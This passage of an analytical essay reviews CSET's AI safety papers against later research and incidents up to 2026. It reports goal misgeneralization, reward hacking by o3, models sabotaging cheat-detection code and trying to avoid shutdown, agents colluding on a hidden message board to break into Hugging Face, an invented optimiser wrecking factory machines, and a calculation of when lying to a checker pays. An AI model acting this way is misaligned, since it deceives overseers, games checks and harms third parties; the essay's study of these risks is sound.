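The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and everything else is worth nothing, so the reward matches exactly what the designer wants. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent became good at getting there. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It could still jump over obstacles as well as before, but it had learned to head right instead of seeking the coin.

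Success rates can hide this. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent usually just ran into a coin that lay in its path, though its success rate might look like a partly successful attempt to get coins. The small difference between the two agents may have come from the trained agent being better at staying alive.

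Langosco and colleagues found that the problem shrank greatly when they put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels. A designer who suspects that the agent is learning the wrong goal can therefore often prevent it, but it is hard to know which coincidences in the training data matter. In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, a preference for colour over shape that nobody could have deduced from the reward.

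Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, defined the phenomenon more broadly, without requiring an agent to have desires or an internal picture of its goal. The system must still be capable of doing the intended task in the new setting, but behave consistently with some other goal. One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and had learned to do it by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always went the wrong way, the agent followed the bot and kept losing points, although it could observe each loss. An incompetent agent that got stuck would have lost far fewer.

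They found the same thing in a language model. They gave it examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown numbers before working out a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" It had learned to ask at least one question before answering.

CSET's three levels can describe this case, since CoinRun's ideal and design specifications agree and only the revealed one differs. But Rudner and Toner use the revealed specification mainly to find errors in the design specification, and here there are none. Their robustness paper doesn't cover the case either, because the failures it describes are wrong answers, such as a fish labelled as a cat, while CoinRun's agent was still highly skilled. DeepMind's framework had already included problems that arise inside a trained system, but experiments on them were new in 2021. Langosco and colleagues adopted the name "goal misgeneralization"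 only later, so it would be unfair to expect CSET to have used it.

The omission still limits the advice. Rudner and Toner told policymakers to ask what objective a system has and what perverse behaviour could result from optimising it. For CoinRun, the correct answers are "get the coin" and "none". An official would also have needed to ask what else the system could have learned that would have worked just as well in training.

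### Instrumental goals and deception

An *instrumental goal* is something a system pursues because it helps with something else. Langosco and colleagues produced a harmless example with a maze full of keys and chests. The agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers instead put in twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, though it had no use for half of them.

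Staying switched on is useful for almost any task, as are money and computing power. Langosco and colleagues warned that an advanced system with the wrong goal might seek power, deceive its operators or prevent them from shutting it down. In 2021 this was an argument supported by toy examples, and a cautious author could reasonably have left it out of a short paper. But without it, readers learn only that a badly specified system will do its task in an unwanted way, and not that it may have a reason to interfere with anyone who tries to correct it.

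Deception also changes CSET's advice about testing. Rudner and Toner thought that the worst misspecifications would escape tests because they are subtle or slow to appear. A system might also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the human-feedback research contained an early hint of how feedback could encourage deception. The researchers had trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but it sometimes moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. People rewarded what looked like a grasp, so the robot learned to produce that appearance without knowing that it was fooling anyone.

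A little arithmetic shows when this pays. Suppose a system earns 1 point if a person believes it has done the work, loses k points if the person catches it lying, and earns nothing for admitting failure. If the person catches a share c of false claims, each false claim is worth on average

(1 − c) − kc

This is positive whenever c is below 1/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1 point, lying gains points on average unless the person catches at least half of the lies. With a penalty of 9 points, catching a tenth is enough. If the work becomes too difficult for people to check, c falls towards zero and no practical penalty will be large enough.

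### The predictions against 2025 and 2026

Rudner and Toner ended by predicting that machine learning would be suited only to "narrow, tightly prescribed settings" until research made significant progress. ChatGPT appeared eleven months later. Learning from human feedback, one of the remedies they had described, helped make it useful for almost any task that involves text.

By 2026 people were using machine learning well beyond narrow, tightly prescribed settings. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in May that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. In August McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Rudner and Toner were wrong if they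 meant to predict how people would use machine learning, but the record is more favourable to them if they meant that wider use would be unsafe until methods of specification improved. Those methods improved enough to make general-purpose systems useful, but did not provide the guarantees that Rudner and Toner had asked for.

They also predicted that systems would go on "obeying the letter, not the spirit" of their designers' rules. Language models turned out to be good at following the spirit of ordinary requests. For example, someone who asks one to plan how a robot should move a mug doesn't have to add that the mug shouldn't be broken. But they still exploited faulty scoring. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, and in under 1 percent at a larger set of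 other tasks. METR thought this was largely because o3 could read the whole scoring program for the research tasks. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether it had acted as the user intended, it answered no all ten times.

In CSET's account, the difficulty lies in conveying the designer's intentions to the system. That account does not fit a model that knows what people want and cheats anyway. The boat in CoastRunners had no concept of a race, but o3 understood what its designers intended and cheated, evidently because its training had also rewarded something else.

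Researchers then tested whether models that learn to cheat on some tasks also misbehave in others. In *School of Reward Hacks* (August 2025), they trained models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as writing a poem to score well under a crude grading rule. GPT-4.1 then misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as fantasising about ruling as a dictator and trying to avoid being shut down.

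Anthropic used more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. At about the point when the model learned to cheat, other kinds of misbehaviour increased. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case prevented most of the other misbehaviour, though the model still cheated. Apparently the model had been learning something about what kind of system it was, as well as how to pass the tests.

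Both experiments made cheating more likely than normal, so they do not show how often this happens by accident. But they weaken the distinction between small specification faults, which CSET left to engineers, and the larger ones that should concern policymakers. A flawed programming test is a very minor specification fault, yet in Anthropic's experiment it led to sabotage of safety research.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. In June 2026 METR reported cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not regard its estimates for the model as robust. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 50 percent if the evaluator counts the cheating as failure, 70 percent if the evaluator counts it as success, and 62.5 percent if the evaluator excludes those tasks. None of these figures shows how many of the 20 tasks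 the model could have done honestly.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, someone broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own AI agents, which it had been testing for cybersecurity skills, had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them.

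METR published an independent investigation on August 26. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have been mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than in stealing the answers, which would have been the more obvious motive. OpenAI paused part of its training of new models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

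Readers of CSET's paper would have recognised the cause that METR identified. OpenAI wanted to know how skilled its agents were, the scorer was a proxy for that skill, and the agents focused on the proxy. METR had to infer the agents' motives from what they did and wrote, so its conclusion about them is tentative. But it suggests that the break-in can be explained without supposing that the agents were hostile to Hugging Face or wanted to escape. They treated access to another company's computers as a means to learn about a score, which makes the break-in a case of instrumental behaviour as well as specification gaming.

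An official who had asked CSET's question about perverse behaviour before the evaluation could have guessed that the agents would target the scorer. But the paper does not cover whether agents might work together, or how to stop them once they have left the test.

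## The same categories in accident scenarios and research counts

In July 2021, four months after the overview, Arnold and Toner used the same three categories in a policy brief on AI accidents. They defined a failure of assurance as people's inability to adequately monitor or control a system while it runs, so CSET's account of AI safety now covered how to stop a system that has gone wrong. They explained each category through short invented stories. In February 2022, Toner used the categories again to count research papers.

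### Twelve invented accidents

Arnold and Toner wrote twelve stories that they described as fictional but plausible, six about robustness and three each about specification and assurance. Most had some basis in real incidents, and all used technology that existed or probably soon would. In one, driverless taxis brake for Bruce Springsteen's face on the sides of buses and cause thousands of collisions. In another, a missile defence system mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and fires interceptors, and China retaliates for what looks like an attack.

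An imaginary power company causes two blackouts. In the first, an engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed, and the company's software shuts down several plants. A year later, the company is using a new version that discards obviously wrong data. The second blackout comes a few months after that, during a heat wave, when the new version earns huge profits by switching the turbines up and down so fast that dozens of them fail, because its objective doesn't account for wear. The data were correct this time, so fixing the robustness failure did nothing to prevent the specification failure.

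These stories could leave an official worried about nuclear war and clouds of chlorine gas, so the reliability framing did not rule out describing very large disasters. In nearly all of the stories, though, the software makes a mistake that its operators would gladly correct if they noticed it in time. Two of the twelve come closer to misalignment risk.

### The chip factory

In one scenario, a company called ChipCorp installs Optimizr, software that runs thousands of simulations a minute to find the best way to reach any goal the managers set. Soon after, Optimizr sends strange instructions to the factory's six lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips and cost more than $100 million each. The instructions trigger an unknown mechanical flaw, the machines overheat and melt down, and ChipCorp goes bankrupt. Investigators discover that the managers had asked Optimizr to minimise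 unplanned outages on the packaging line that quarter. Without lithography machines there are no chips to package, so the packaging line never starts and cannot have an outage.

Suppose the line would otherwise have had three outages. Destroying $600 million of equipment improves the result under the stated objective from three outages to zero, because the objective doesn't include the equipment's value.

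Optimizr could also have reached zero by leaving the machines idle, but a manager would probably have switched them back on. If that was 90 percent likely, idling the machines would leave an expected 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 outages, while destroying them would leave none. Software that plans this well has a reason to choose results that people can't undo. A badly chosen goal can lead to loss of control in this way, but Arnold and Toner didn't take the story that far. They presented it as reward hacking, like the boat that went in circles, and hoped that testing would catch most failures of this kind.

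It is unclear how Optimizr could have exploited a flaw that nobody knew about, since it planned with simulations built from the factory's schematics and sensor data, unless the schematics implied the flaw and no engineer had noticed. The endnote gives two inspirations for the story, a cyberattack that damaged a German steel mill and a 2013 paper by Tom Murphy about a program that played Nintendo games. The program is best known for pausing Tetris just before it would have lost. Neither case involved software destroying equipment to meet a target, since Murphy's program harmed nothing and human hackers caused the damage in Germany.

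### The autopilot

In the last of the twelve stories, faulty wiring upsets an aircraft's heading indicator on the way into Dallas, and the autopilot banks hard. The pilots pull back on the control wheel, but a feature called "smart stabilization" softens sudden movements of the wheel to keep them from destabilising the plane. The plane crashes into a hotel and kills hundreds of people.

If the autopilot pushes with a strength of 20 and the pilots push back with 30, the pilots can overpower it, unless a feature that softens their movements halves their push to 15. An engineer chose to soften those movements for a sensible reason, and the autopilot did not learn to resist anyone. Another engineer could find the feature and remove it.

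Arnold and Toner introduced the story with the claim that an AI system might actively resist control, either by design or as a strategy "learned" during training, but the story illustrates only resistance by design. The claim has no endnote. The next endnote, attached to the autopilot story, cites testimony and an incident record about the Boeing 737 MAX. Arnold and Toner acknowledged elsewhere in the brief that the 737 MAX did not use machine learning.

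The brief claims that a system might learn to resist control, but a sceptical official could not have used any of its 54 endnotes to check this. It could have supported the claim with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Russell's comment, which both raise the problem of systems that avoid being switched off, but its endnotes cite them for other points.

In the other two assurance stories, people could have intervened but didn't. A tanker's captain relies on a computer vision system without posting a lookout, and the ship hits debris in fog. On New Year's Day, dispatchers in New York watch software send ambulances from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens. They don't intervene because the software's odd decisions had always turned out well. An off switch doesn't help if people trust a system's good record too much to use it, and a misaligned system could build up such a record too.

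### Risk factors and recommendations

Arnold and Toner expected severe accidents to be more likely under five conditions:

- competitors push an organisation to cut corners
- the AI is part of a complicated system whose components depend on each other in obscure ways
- the system acts too fast for people to step in
- its users lack training or attention
- many copies of one model are in use at once

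The danger of many copies is easy to miss because the average number of failures may not change. Suppose each of 10,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the cars fail independently, about ten will fail each day. If they all share one flaw that makes them fail on one day in 1,000, the average is still ten a day, but all 10,000 fail on the same day. Emergency services can cope with ten crashes a day much more easily than with 10,000 at once.

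The five conditions cover how people build and use a system and how fast it runs. They leave out how well it can plan and how much it can reach, even though Optimizr could do its damage only because it was directly connected to the machines. An official who checked a project against this list would have no reason to worry more about a system just because it was more capable.

The brief recommended that policymakers collect reports of AI accidents and near misses, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for aviation. They could either offer companies confidentiality or require them to disclose certain incidents. The brief also recommended funding safety research, as well as standards and testing, including a National AI Testbed run by NIST where developers could stress-test their systems on standard data. Finally, it recommended working with other countries, possibly including China,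 which faces the same accident risks.

These recommendations would also help with misalignment, some more than others. Accident reports work well in aviation because crashes are obvious, but an AI system that quietly pursues the wrong goal may never cause an incident that anyone recognises. Research funding can help even without a recognised incident, as long as some of it goes to alignment. Arnold and Toner, citing a 2019 opinion column, wrote that government and industry spent billions of dollars a year on AI research, almost none of it on safety.

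### Counting papers by who cites whom

Seven months later, Toner and Ashwin Acharya published a CSET data brief that counted research papers rather than money. They used CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters by the citations between them. A cluster can include papers on the same subject even when researchers use different words for it.

Toner and Acharya took their search terms from three lists of safety topics, including DeepMind's. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of papers contained one of the terms and at least half were about AI. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13. For each of these, they read a random sample of titles and abstracts large enough to estimate the share of relevant papers to within 10 percentage points. They dropped any cluster where that share was below 40 percent, which left eight clusters with 15,197 papers in total.

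| Category | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 2,500 to 2,900 |

The last column shows the size of each cluster multiplied by its estimated share of relevant papers. Reward learning has a range because the brief gives two different estimates for each of two clusters in that category. For one of them, the estimate is 81 percent in the main text and 56 percent in an appendix.

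Reward learning, a set of methods in which a system learns what its objective should be, replaced specification because it is one way to deal with specification problems. The substitution did not work very well, because all three clusters were about robots that interact with people, and much of the research aimed to make robots respond better to individual users. The most cited paper was a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations. Toner and Acharya called reward learning an "awkward fit" for AI safety. They also used interpretability for the remaining category, which again left out the control that Arnold and Toner had included in assurance.

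Toner and Acharya's search terms included "AI alignment", "superintelligence" and "corrigibility", which means a system's willingness to let people correct it. But the 5 percent threshold made small subjects easy to miss. A hundred alignment papers in a cluster of 3,000 papers on reinforcement learning would make up 3.3 percent of it, so the cluster would not qualify unless papers matching other search terms raised the share to 5 percent. They acknowledged that they had probably missed relevant papers scattered across other clusters.

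CSET found one cluster of 1,268 papers about the risks of advanced AI and described it in an appendix. Its most cited works included Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, though Ray Kurzweil's futurist book *The Singularity Is Near* was cited far more often than either. CSET estimated that 41 percent of the cluster's papers were relevant, just enough to pass its test, but left the cluster out of the count because fewer than half of the papers were about AI by its measure and the cluster was not mainly technical. The rules were consistent, but they kept the research closest to misalignment risk out of the main findings.

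Robustness research had grown fastest, from almost nothing before 2014 to a boom after 2017, and most of it was about adversarial examples. The United States published the most in all three areas. China's output was growing quickly in robustness but lagged far behind in interpretability, where the European Union was a close second. Toner and Acharya suggested that the EU's strong showing in interpretability might be due to its 2016 privacy law, which had raised the possibility that companies would have to explain automated decisions. The brief shows these national differences in charts without giving percentages.

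The 15,197 papers were about 0.8 percent of the 1.9 million in all AI clusters, so the brief concluded that safety might make up less than 1 percent of AI research. In a later summary of the brief, Acharya asked how meaningful the growth in safety research was, given that AI research overall was also growing rapidly.

### The Observatory's wider definition

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data tools for the public, later defined AI safety research as research on "ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. This definition uses the reliability framing, but ETO's accompanying list of topics is much broader than the three categories of 2022. It includes alignment with human values and intentions, the monitoring and control of AI systems, bias, fairness, user training and ways for AI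 systems to work with people.

The exclusions affect alignment more than most subjects. ETO does not normally count research agendas, and is less likely to count a paper that mainly reframes a problem or poses questions for later research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* are largely research agendas, so ETO would probably exclude both. It might also exclude a theoretical paper on whether a future system would resist shutdown, because it requires research to bear directly on systems in real-world use. ETO warned readers mainly interested in longer-term concerns that its figures might describe a different body of research from the one they had in mind.

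More than a million papers were too many to label by hand, so ETO trained a classifier. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff labelled 2,806 articles, and other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them. The labels agreed 75 percent of the time, which shows that the boundary is blurred even for people who share a definition. In tests, people had given the same label to 73 percent of the articles that the classifier marked as safety research, and the classifier found 80 percent of the articles that people had labelled that way.

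Those accuracy figures may not hold for AI research as a whole. Suppose a classifier finds 80 percent of safety papers and wrongly marks 1 percent of other papers. In a test set of 1,000 papers, half of them about safety, it marks 400 correctly and 5 wrongly. In 1,000 ordinary AI papers, perhaps 20 of them about safety, it marks 16 correctly and about 10 wrongly. ETO chose some of its test articles from safety conferences and workshops, so the full count could well contain a higher share of errors than the test did. ETO tells readers to treat its numbers as estimates.

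### How large the field appears

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gave the first count in April 2024, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* updated it a year later. The 2026 edition covers research up to 2024.

| Years | AI safety articles | With a US author | With a Chinese author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% |
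| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% |

The total in the last row is inferred from the country figures. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with a US author, or 21 percent of the world total, which implies a total of about 56,000. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives roughly 1.85 million articles, so safety research was about 3 percent of AI research. ETO's two earlier estimates were both 2 percent.

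The apparent drop in the American share is probably not real. The last two periods have five years in common, yet the number of articles with a US author falls from about 13,500 to 11,829. Without a change in method, American researchers would have had to publish far less on safety in 2024 than in 2018, but by ETO's figures their output rose 66 percent between 2019 and 2024. A likelier cause is better data on where authors work, which ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* lists among the changes behind the new edition. Comparisons within one edition are more reliable. In the latest, safety makes up about 4.5 percent of AI articles with a US author and 1.5 percent of those with a Chinese author. However, ETO doesn't cover research that appeared only in Chinese, and China's safety output grew much faster than America's between 2019 and 2024, by 365 percent.

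Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* presented the first count as evidence of neglect. It led with the 2 percent figure and suggested that officials who cared about safety would achieve more by funding basic AI research than by passing a comprehensive AI law. It noted that ETO defined safety broadly, not only as existential risk, but an official who remembered only the percentage could easily assume that all the articles counted were about keeping advanced AI under control.

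*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a narrower definition of safety and found far fewer papers. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 onwards. It counted work on frontier AI and misalignment as safety, and put fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in separate groups. It found 2,328 safety papers, whose share of the total rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in the part of 2026 covered so far. Only 585 date from 2019 to 2024, a period for which ETO found about 56,000 articles. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since much safety research never appears at these conferences, but that is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

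Even the narrower count consists mostly of research that fits the categories in CSET's 2021 papers. Interpretability is the largest subject, with 657 papers. Alignment training has 457, adversarial robustness has 298, scheming and deception have 34, and control has nine. A government could therefore double AI safety research, by ETO's definition, without funding any new papers on how to keep control of a system that resists correction.

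*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that only about 620 people work full-time on technical AI safety. If they had written all of ETO's articles, each would have had to produce about 90 in six years. Most of the articles must therefore come from other researchers, many of whom are probably trying to make a medical classifier fairer or a camera more reliable in the rain.

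## What the authors and CSET said about advanced AI outside the series

In January 2022, a month after CSET published the specification paper, Toner told an interviewer that some scientists believed future AI systems might deceive the people who made them. She and Rudner had written nothing like that in the series. They may have doubted the claim, thought it unsuitable for an audience of officials, or left it out because CSET did not work on such questions. Toner's interviews and CSET's other publications give some evidence of which explanation is right.

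### The January 2022 interview

In *The Risks of AI*, Corr (2022) asked Toner by email what unintended outcomes AI might have. Toner replied that some were already happening, such as discriminatory lending software, driverless car crashes and social media algorithms that promote radicalising posts. In the medium term, she expected more failures of this kind, with worse consequences, unless research made AI more reliable, transparent and fair. In the longer term, she wrote, "some scientists believe" that systems better at making decisions and pursuing goals might learn to hoard resources, deceive their creators or find other undesirable ways to achieve the goals people had given them.

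Only the last step goes beyond the series. In the specification paper, Rudner and Toner had warned that problems "may begin to bite" as systems took on more complex work. In the interview, Toner described what the effects might be and linked them to the systems' growing ability to pursue goals.

She did not name the scientists, say whether she agreed with them or give any evidence. At the time the evidence was small experiments, such as the maze with too many keys, and arguments about incentives. Her wording was also close to the idea of specification, because people programmed the ends and only the means are wrong. That fits Optimizr, the imaginary software that wrecked a chip factory to meet its target, but not the agent in CoinRun, which had learned the wrong goal.

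Toner classed all these outcomes as accidents, using a scheme by the researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe that also covers misuse and the ways AI changes the systems around it. An accident here is any outcome that nobody intended, which can include deception. When Corr asked about military AI, Toner came close to the series' three categories without naming them. She wrote that a lot depended on building reliable, secure and interpretable systems that could work towards "nuanced goals".

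These were personal remarks in an outside journal, though CSET linked to them in a notice on its website. They also help date the fifth paper. Ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Toner said she was already working on an introduction to uncertainty quantification, so she and Rudner must have added the paper's ChatGPT opening later.

### What CSET's leaders had said before the series

In July 2019, six months after CSET opened, Toner appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also received money from CSET's main funder. The host asked whether CSET considered machine-learning systems that could reason generally and learn new tasks as people do. She replied that this was "not something that I consider in my day job", though it was interesting to read about at weekends (Wiblin and Harris 2019, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*). She said people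 in Washington regarded the idea with healthy scepticism. CSET wanted its work to be useful for upcoming decisions, so the subject was not "in our wheelhouse". Many of the podcast's listeners took advanced AI very seriously and would probably have preferred a different answer.

In the same interview, Toner suggested testing claims about AI by replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" and seeing whether the sentence still makes sense. The test worked well on the proposal they were discussing, which was to keep AI research inside American borders, but it works badly on misalignment. "Advanced statistics may hide from its operators" sounds absurd, but so did "advanced statistics will write your computer program" in 2019, and AI now writes programs.

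Matheny, CSET's first director, gave the public a similar message in Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, from the centre's early days. He said that people should worry most about how brittle AI systems were, not how powerful they were, and that someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science could fool most of them. He thought they were less likely to lead to Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, than to "digital Flubber", after the uncontrollable bouncing goo in a Disney comedy.

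Matheny had written a paper in 2007 on how to reduce the risk of human extinction, according to The Cipher Brief's *Meet The ‘Apocaloptimist’ of National Security*. When Open Philanthropy explained its grant, it described him as "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies". His advice about brittleness concerned what to focus on "right now", so he could give it sincerely while fearing something worse later. An official who read only the Q&A would not have learned of that fear.

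Harris (2021) interviewed Toner in *The strategic and security implications of AI*, published on January 6, 2021, two months before the overview. When asked which area concerned her most, Toner chose the alignment problem. She said she didn't work on it much from day to day, but thought it was "really going to be huge" for how people and computers work together. She described it as the problem of conveying what people care about to systems that do more and more of their thinking for them.

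Toner said some people framed this as whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a person across most tasks, would share human values. She preferred to explain it with Facebook's news feed. Facebook wanted a product people would like, measured that by engagement, and ended up with users who kept scrolling and wished they didn't. She called this a fairly low-stakes example of a problem that would grow as people handed more activity over to machines. She expressed this concern as her own, unlike in her later remark to Corr.

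### Doubt, audience or remit

Given Toner's answer to Harris, it is very unlikely that she kept misaligned AI out of the series because she thought it unimportant. We can't infer Rudner's views from her answer. He was the machine-learning researcher of the two and may have had his own view of what the evidence supported.

CSET's remit partly explains the omission. If generally capable AI was outside the centre's field in 2019, an author in 2021 would not have included it by default. But CSET did not forbid the subject. In July 2021, between the third and fourth papers, it published Arnold and Toner's brief on accidents, which warned that a system might learn to resist control.

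The intended readers probably explain more of the series' focus on present failures. Toner told Harris that members of Congress want to know whether something is already affecting their constituents, while a Defense Department office responsible for future technology cares much more about what is likely to exist later. A series for policymakers in general had to satisfy readers like those in Congress. Toner also thought that some present problems, including robustness and interpretability, would carry over into the future. It mattered little if her phone misidentified photographs of noodles, but people would be tempted to use more capable systems where mistakes had serious consequences. She could therefore expect lessons about today's failures to remain useful to officials.

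None of these interviews is about the series, so they cannot show that anyone decided to leave the subject out. They also can't rule out that the authors avoided it for fear of looking eccentric. Toner knew that officials were sceptical about generally capable AI, and CSET was a new think tank with a reputation to build. Either that fear or a simple wish to be useful to readers would have led to much the same papers.

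The choice of readers doesn't explain everything, though. In January 2021, Toner described alignment in almost the same way that she and Rudner defined specification that December, and both times the example was social media. Members of Congress already knew about Facebook, so Toner and Rudner could have told them that researchers called this the alignment problem without asking them to believe anything about AGI.

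### Frontier systems in 2023

CSET's publications changed after the release of ChatGPT. In May 2023, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement listing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July, CSET and Google DeepMind held an online roundtable on *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose systems.

CSET's *Summary of "Skating to Where the Puck is Going"* lists abilities that developers had begun to test models for: acquiring resources and copying themselves, deceiving the people observing them, making long-term plans, and *situational awareness*, an understanding of their own training and testing. Eighteen months earlier, Toner had attributed fears about resources and deception to "some scientists."

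Such tests measure what a system can do, not what it would try to do. A model that can copy itself when a tester asks may never do so unasked. Better tools may also let a model succeed at a test it failed a month earlier. In the executive summary, CSET called the tests a productive first step that could at best give early warning of some risks.

The list also doesn't fit the 2021 categories well. The ability to deceive becomes a failure of robustness, assurance or specification only if the system uses it when nobody wanted it to. The list is useful to officials because it identifies systems to watch before anything goes wrong, which Arnold and Toner's conditions for severe accidents did not do.

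The participants expected AI to improve quickly. They pointed to five capabilities that developers were already adding: handling images and sound as well as text, using tools, planning, remembering more, and working with other AI systems. The agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face combined several of these.

CSET stated that the themes of the roundtable did not necessarily reflect its own views or Google DeepMind's, so the publication is better evidence of what CSET thought officials should hear about than of what it believed. The recommendations would have made sense to readers of the 2021 papers, and included more expertise inside government, outside testing, reporting requirements and plans for responding to AI accidents. In workshops that summer with the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, CSET examined how to regulate frontier AI and concluded that no existing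 proposal was ready to become law.

This shift follows from a rule Toner described in 2019, which was to work on what officials would soon have to decide. Generally capable AI was outside that rule while no official had a decision to make about it, but by 2023 several did. The shift therefore does not show that anyone at CSET had changed their mind.

### Testimony and agents in 2024

On September 17, 2024, Toner testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. She said the biggest gap between how insiders and the public saw AI companies concerned AGI. She testified that the leading companies were entirely serious about building it, and that many people inside them thought it would at least be extraordinarily disruptive and at worst could lead to human extinction.

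Toner's two years on OpenAI's board put her in a good position to testify about what people in the industry believed, but her testimony was not evidence that they were right. As in her answer to Corr, she attributed the most frightening possibility to others. Her recommendations, such as transparency requirements, outside audits and whistleblower protections, did not depend on that possibility being real. A senator who thought talk of extinction was marketing could still want to know what the companies were testing and what their employees were afraid to report.

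The next month CSET published *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a report on a workshop about AI agents, systems that carry out complicated goals with little supervision. Toner was its lead author. The report covered what makes a system an agent, which existing risks agents make worse and where people could intervene. A customer has time to reconsider a bad investment that a chatbot recommends, but an agent with access to the account may already have bought it, so the ability to stop a system becomes an ordinary commercial concern.

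### Alignment as steering

In 2025 Toner started a newsletter, *Rising Tide*, under her own name. In one essay she argued that the core challenge of alignment is "steerability", which she separated from philosophical questions about human values. For example, a government and a company can argue about what an AI model should refuse to do only if someone knows how to make the model reliably follow either answer. People who hear "alignment" often think first of whose values should win, and may miss this earlier technical problem.

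She had already used the metaphor in January 2021, when she asked Harris's listeners how well people would be able to "continue to steer the future". Steerability is close to specification as Rudner and Toner defined it, since both concern getting a system to do what its designers want. But steerability also suggests correcting a system that is already running, an idea largely missing from their paper.

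Wiblin interviewed Toner again that September, and she proposed moving the discussion of AI safety towards more practical and nuanced concepts. She was by then CSET's interim executive director, which makes her personal views harder to separate from the institution's direction. The wording of the 2021 papers may reflect her usual preference rather than a strategy for one audience, since she has chosen practical terms even when writing for readers who already know the subject well.

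### AI that builds AI

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) is CSET's fullest treatment of losing control of AI. It reports on a July 2025 workshop where people from leading AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits discussed what would happen if AI systems took over more of the research that improves AI. In 2019 Toner had called generally capable AI weekend reading, but CSET now told officials that automating AI research could be a source of "major strategic surprise" and called for preparation.

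Toner and colleagues described two dangers. People would understand and control less of the research, and would have less time to react to its results. Suppose a company's reviewers can check 200 software changes a week, and one change in 1,000 contains a serious hidden fault. The reviewers can check every change when people write 200 a week, but only a tenth of them when AI agents write 2,000. On average, two of those 2,000 changes would be faulty, and 1.8 of the faulty ones would go in unreviewed. This happens whether the faults are mistakes or an agent introduced them deliberately.

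Several participants emphasised that an AI system could deliberately use the research process to advance misaligned goals while few people were watching. It might pick up those goals by accident during training, or a malicious person might instil them. Toner and colleagues introduced this part as more speculative. After the workshop but before the report came out, OpenAI published its tests for scheming and Anthropic reported that a model had sabotaged safety code.

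They did not organise the report by the 2021 categories, but its main concern, whether people can understand and control AI, matches Arnold and Toner's definition of assurance. They also included goals that arise accidentally in training, a problem that Rudner and Toner's specification paper had missed. On the most extreme outcome, an irreversible loss of control that could end in human extinction, they again quoted others, in this case a warning from some of the field's leaders.

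The participants disagreed about how likely any of this was, but there was broad agreement that runaway progress was possible. Their disagreement turned partly on whether improvements feed on themselves. Suppose an advance of size 1 lets AI systems produce a further advance of size r, which leads to another of size r², and so on:

total advance = 1 + r + r² + r³ + …

If r is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2 and progress levels off. If r is 1.2, each advance is larger than the one before and the total grows without limit. Toner and colleagues called these outcomes "fizzle" and "explosion". Nobody knows the value of r, which could fall as researchers use up the easy discoveries.

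Other participants expected the tasks that AI could not do to hold everything back. Engineers know this effect as *Amdahl's law*. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, then

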